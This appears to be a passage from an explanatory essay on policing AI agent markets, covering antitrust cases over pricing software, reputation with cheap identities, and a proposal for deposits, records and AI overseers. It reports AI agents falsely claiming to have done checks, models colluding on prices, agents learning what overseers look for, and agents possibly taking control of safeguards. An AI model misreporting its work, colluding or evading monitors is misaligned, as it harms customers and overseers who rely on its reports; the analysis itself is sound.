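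Firms that share pricing software are easier to challenge under antitrust law. Fisher (2025) describes US cases in which plaintiffs allege that competitors sent private data to one pricing provider and accepted its recommendations. The provider is then the hub of the alleged conspiracy and the firms are its spokes. In July 2026, a US appeals court allowed such a case against Atlantic City casino hotels to continue. 何 (2026) reports in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* that the hotels allegedly gave a program called Rainmaker their private room rates and occupancy figures and followed its advice about 90% of the time. The court decided only that the claim was plausible, not that the hotels had broken the law.

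Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports further action over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a court let a group of states pursue their own claims. The department now tells firms that they should know what data their pricing tools use and where the results go. Regulators elsewhere are still watching the issue. trend's *Neue Gefahr* (2026) quotes Austria's competition chief, Natalie Harsdorf, who warned in December that monitoring competition would become more important as people came to depend on AI.

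These cases fit the idea of a hub better than Lee's experiment does, where four models from four developers never exchanged a message. It would also be hard to decide whom to blame in that experiment, because a court's choice of firm would depend on whether it looked for the leader or the largest profit. The seller that raised the price earned the least of the three models that colluded, while the one that gained most mainly followed.

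Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and forbid rules that keep prices high by punishing price cuts. This would be more direct than looking for secret messages, but would work best on programs with fixed rules. A test of a language model would have to reproduce the firm's prompt, the data the firm supplies and how often the agent can act, because Bichler and colleagues found that these details can change the result.

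### What agent markets can detect, trace and punish

Policing could do more good where agents have to deliver what they promise. Suppose a supplier's agent falsely reports that it has checked a shipment. Someone has to notice, trace the report to the responsible firm, and make that firm lose more than it saved by skipping the check. Policing requires all three steps, so excellent tools for one of them aren't enough.

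There is little field evidence on how often this happens. Keppo and colleagues mention that Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small real shop and that Delta Air Lines uses generative AI for some domestic fares, but they judged in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced public data at scale. The clearest examples of exploitation come from simulations. *Institutional AI*, for instance, describes work by Affonso in which sellers and shopping platforms learned separately, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of customers' AI agents, leaving customers worse off.

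The table compares the main tools that firms, platforms and governments could use.

| Tool | Does it detect cheating? | Does it show who cheated? | Does it impose a cost the cheat can't escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | No | Yes, if it names the owner | No |
| Shared message and payment protocol | Only missing or malformed steps | In part, through the accounts involved | Only if the buyer can withhold payment |
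| Transaction record | Yes, if the cheating leaves a trace | Yes, with reliable identifiers | No |
| Exclusion from a platform | No | No | Only if the cheat can't return or go elsewhere |
| Owner's liability | No, but it gives victims a reason to look | A court has to establish this | Yes, if the owner has assets within reach |
| Outside assessor in a laboratory | It can find a model's tendencies | It can identify the model, but not the firm that misused it | Only if the developer loses by a bad report |

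Shared protocols such as A2A are the furthest along, but a false report can still follow the required format. A protocol helps detect cheating only if it requires evidence that is hard to fake, such as readings from the buyer's own sensors. Payment systems have the same limitation, since they can show that money moved but not that the goods were safe.

Records have a similar limit. If the supplier's agent falsely writes "checked" in a log that nobody can alter, the log doesn't show that the entry is false. If the goods later turn out to be faulty, the buyer can use the log to prove what the supplier claimed. A good record therefore helps more with attributing cheating than with detecting it, unless the cheating leaves a pattern across many transactions.

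Excluding an agent from a platform resembles the bobtail squid's exclusion of bacteria that don't glow, except that the agent can usually find another platform. The more of a market a platform controls, the more business an excluded agent loses, but a dominant platform can also shut out an agent because it competes with the platform's own services. According to a news headline, a US court limited how far a federal anti-hacking law applies to AI tools, in a case that Amazon brought against the AI company Perplexity. Platforms may therefore have to rely more on contracts and technical barriers to keep unwanted agents out.

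Liability can fall on an agent's owner, who keeps the profit from cheating and can change the agent. It is harder to apply when several agents contribute to the harm, which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a "problem of many hands" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. If the retailer's agent relies on a summary from the shipper's agent, which relied on the supplier's false report, each owner can blame another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest corporate law as a precedent, since courts can hold a company responsible without deciding which employee was at fault. The precedent works less well for three firms that share no legal identity.

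AI developers have also begun to let outside assessors work inside their laboratories. An assessor can test a model before thousands of firms use it, and may see training results that customers can't. This could reveal that a model often claims to have done work it skipped. But the assessor can't police individual transactions, because it doesn't see the supplier's instructions or the deal between the supplier and the retailer. Its reports deter a developer only if the developer can't suppress them and customers act on them.

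One such report could affect many deals because a few developers supply most agents. Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026) reports that, according to France's competition authority, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control more than 84% of the sector. If firms chose developers in proportion to their shares, two firms picked at random would use the same developer at least 23% of the time.

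### Cheap new identities

Punishment by reputation fails if a cheat can easily take a new name, as people could on the early internet by opening a new account. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* and found that much cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have earned a good reputation.

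In the earlier example, honest partners earn 1 per round and a cheat earns 3. If others trust newcomers, the cheat can change its name every round and always earn 3. If newcomers earn nothing in their first three rounds, the cheat averages only 0.75 per round, but each honest newcomer also loses three rounds of income, which is 3% of its income if it stays for 100 rounds and 30% if it stays for ten.

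Distrust of newcomers is wasteful, but hard to improve on when players can easily change their names. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement can produce much more cooperation in a large population where players meet at random, stay for a limited time, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. The mistakes matter because they sometimes give honest players a bad record, so some punishment falls on players who didn't cheat.

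AI makes the problem worse because firms replace agents often. If each replacement starts as a newcomer, honest firms face the burdens placed on newcomers every time. If a new agent instead keeps the old one's name, the good record under that name may have been earned by a model no longer in use.

Copying agents also weakens any penalty that consists only of waiting. In the example, a firm could open four accounts and start them one round apart. While three copies waited, the fourth could cheat, so the firm would again earn 3 in every round, compared with 1 for an honest firm with only enough goods for one deal per round. A firm can run four agents for little more than the computing costs, whereas a person can't easily serve four probation periods at once. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can also act through proxies and create other agents, which makes it harder to tell how many independent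 parties are present.

Van Deursen's seminar presentation *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* lists two remedies from the original paper: payments for identifiers and identifier commitments. A payment makes every new name expensive, whether a firm opens its accounts one after another or all at once, but it also keeps out honest firms that expect to earn little. A commitment binds a participant to a name that it can't replace. This avoids the fee but requires some way to stop one participant from registering twice.

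For AI agents, reputation should attach to the owner. If one owner runs 100 copies and any of them cheats, that should count against the owner and reduce trust in the other 99. This removes most of the advantage of copying and lets owners replace agents without losing a good reputation. An owner who can cheaply set up a new company could still escape a bad reputation, so a market would also need to know who controls the companies that take part.

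### Proposals for governed agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combine many of these tools in a proposal for controlled markets of AI agents. They designed it for future networks that might become far more capable than any agent within them, and they cite Hammond and colleagues (2025) on the risk that groups of agents may collude or fail to coordinate. But much of the design would also help a retailer and a supplier today.

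Every agent, including any created by another agent, would have a cryptographic identifier that links it to its verified legal owner. A tamper-proof record would store what agents did and the main reasons for their decisions. If an agent broke the rules, the market could quickly revoke its credentials, freeze its deposit and flag its history for investigation. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) adds a positive incentive, since agents with a good reputation could charge more for their work and would have more to lose by cheating.

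The deposit is the most direct answer to identities that are easy to create. Before taking on an important task, an agent would place money in escrow, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. In the example above, cheating brings 2 more than honesty. To deter cheating, the deposit must exceed 4 if the overseer catches half of all cheats, and 20 if it catches only a tenth. Honest firms would have to lock up the same amount, so poor detection makes trade more expensive for everyone, even if no firm cheats.

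The AI overseer may be the weakest part of this arrangement. AI judges tend to favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, so a poorly chosen overseer could let some cheats keep their deposits while taking money from honest agents. Cheats may also learn what the overseer looks for. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping some monitoring rules secret and changing them, as financial auditors do, so that agents can't stay just below a known limit.

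Firms also need a reason to join, since careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The proposal would give careful agents certificates that let them charge more, and would require insurance, with higher premiums for riskier agents. An insurer that has to pay for damage has a reason to look for cheating, much as a partner that shares in the group's output has a reason to police. But this works only if insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones better than customers can.

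Open records pose a further difficulty because information that exposes a cheat may also help a cartel. Germany's rules on publishing petrol prices gave pricing algorithms data to learn from and let them monitor competitors perfectly. When Keppo and colleagues reduced one agent's access to such data in experiments, the excess in prices fell by about two thirds. A market could limit this danger by recording whether an agent carried out a safety check while hiding what it charged. Overseers could still inspect the prices for signs of collusion, such as rivals always changing them together.

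Whoever runs the identifiers, records and deposits would have great power over the firms that depend on them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful companies, or a group of AI agents, could take control of these systems and turn off the safeguards or use them against others. Several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene would reduce the risk, although firms would have to pay for them. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that many of their measures still need developing.

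Competing developers could try to build such a system together, but they would have to agree on whom to exclude and what information to share. Competition authorities are usually suspicious of such agreements. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem.
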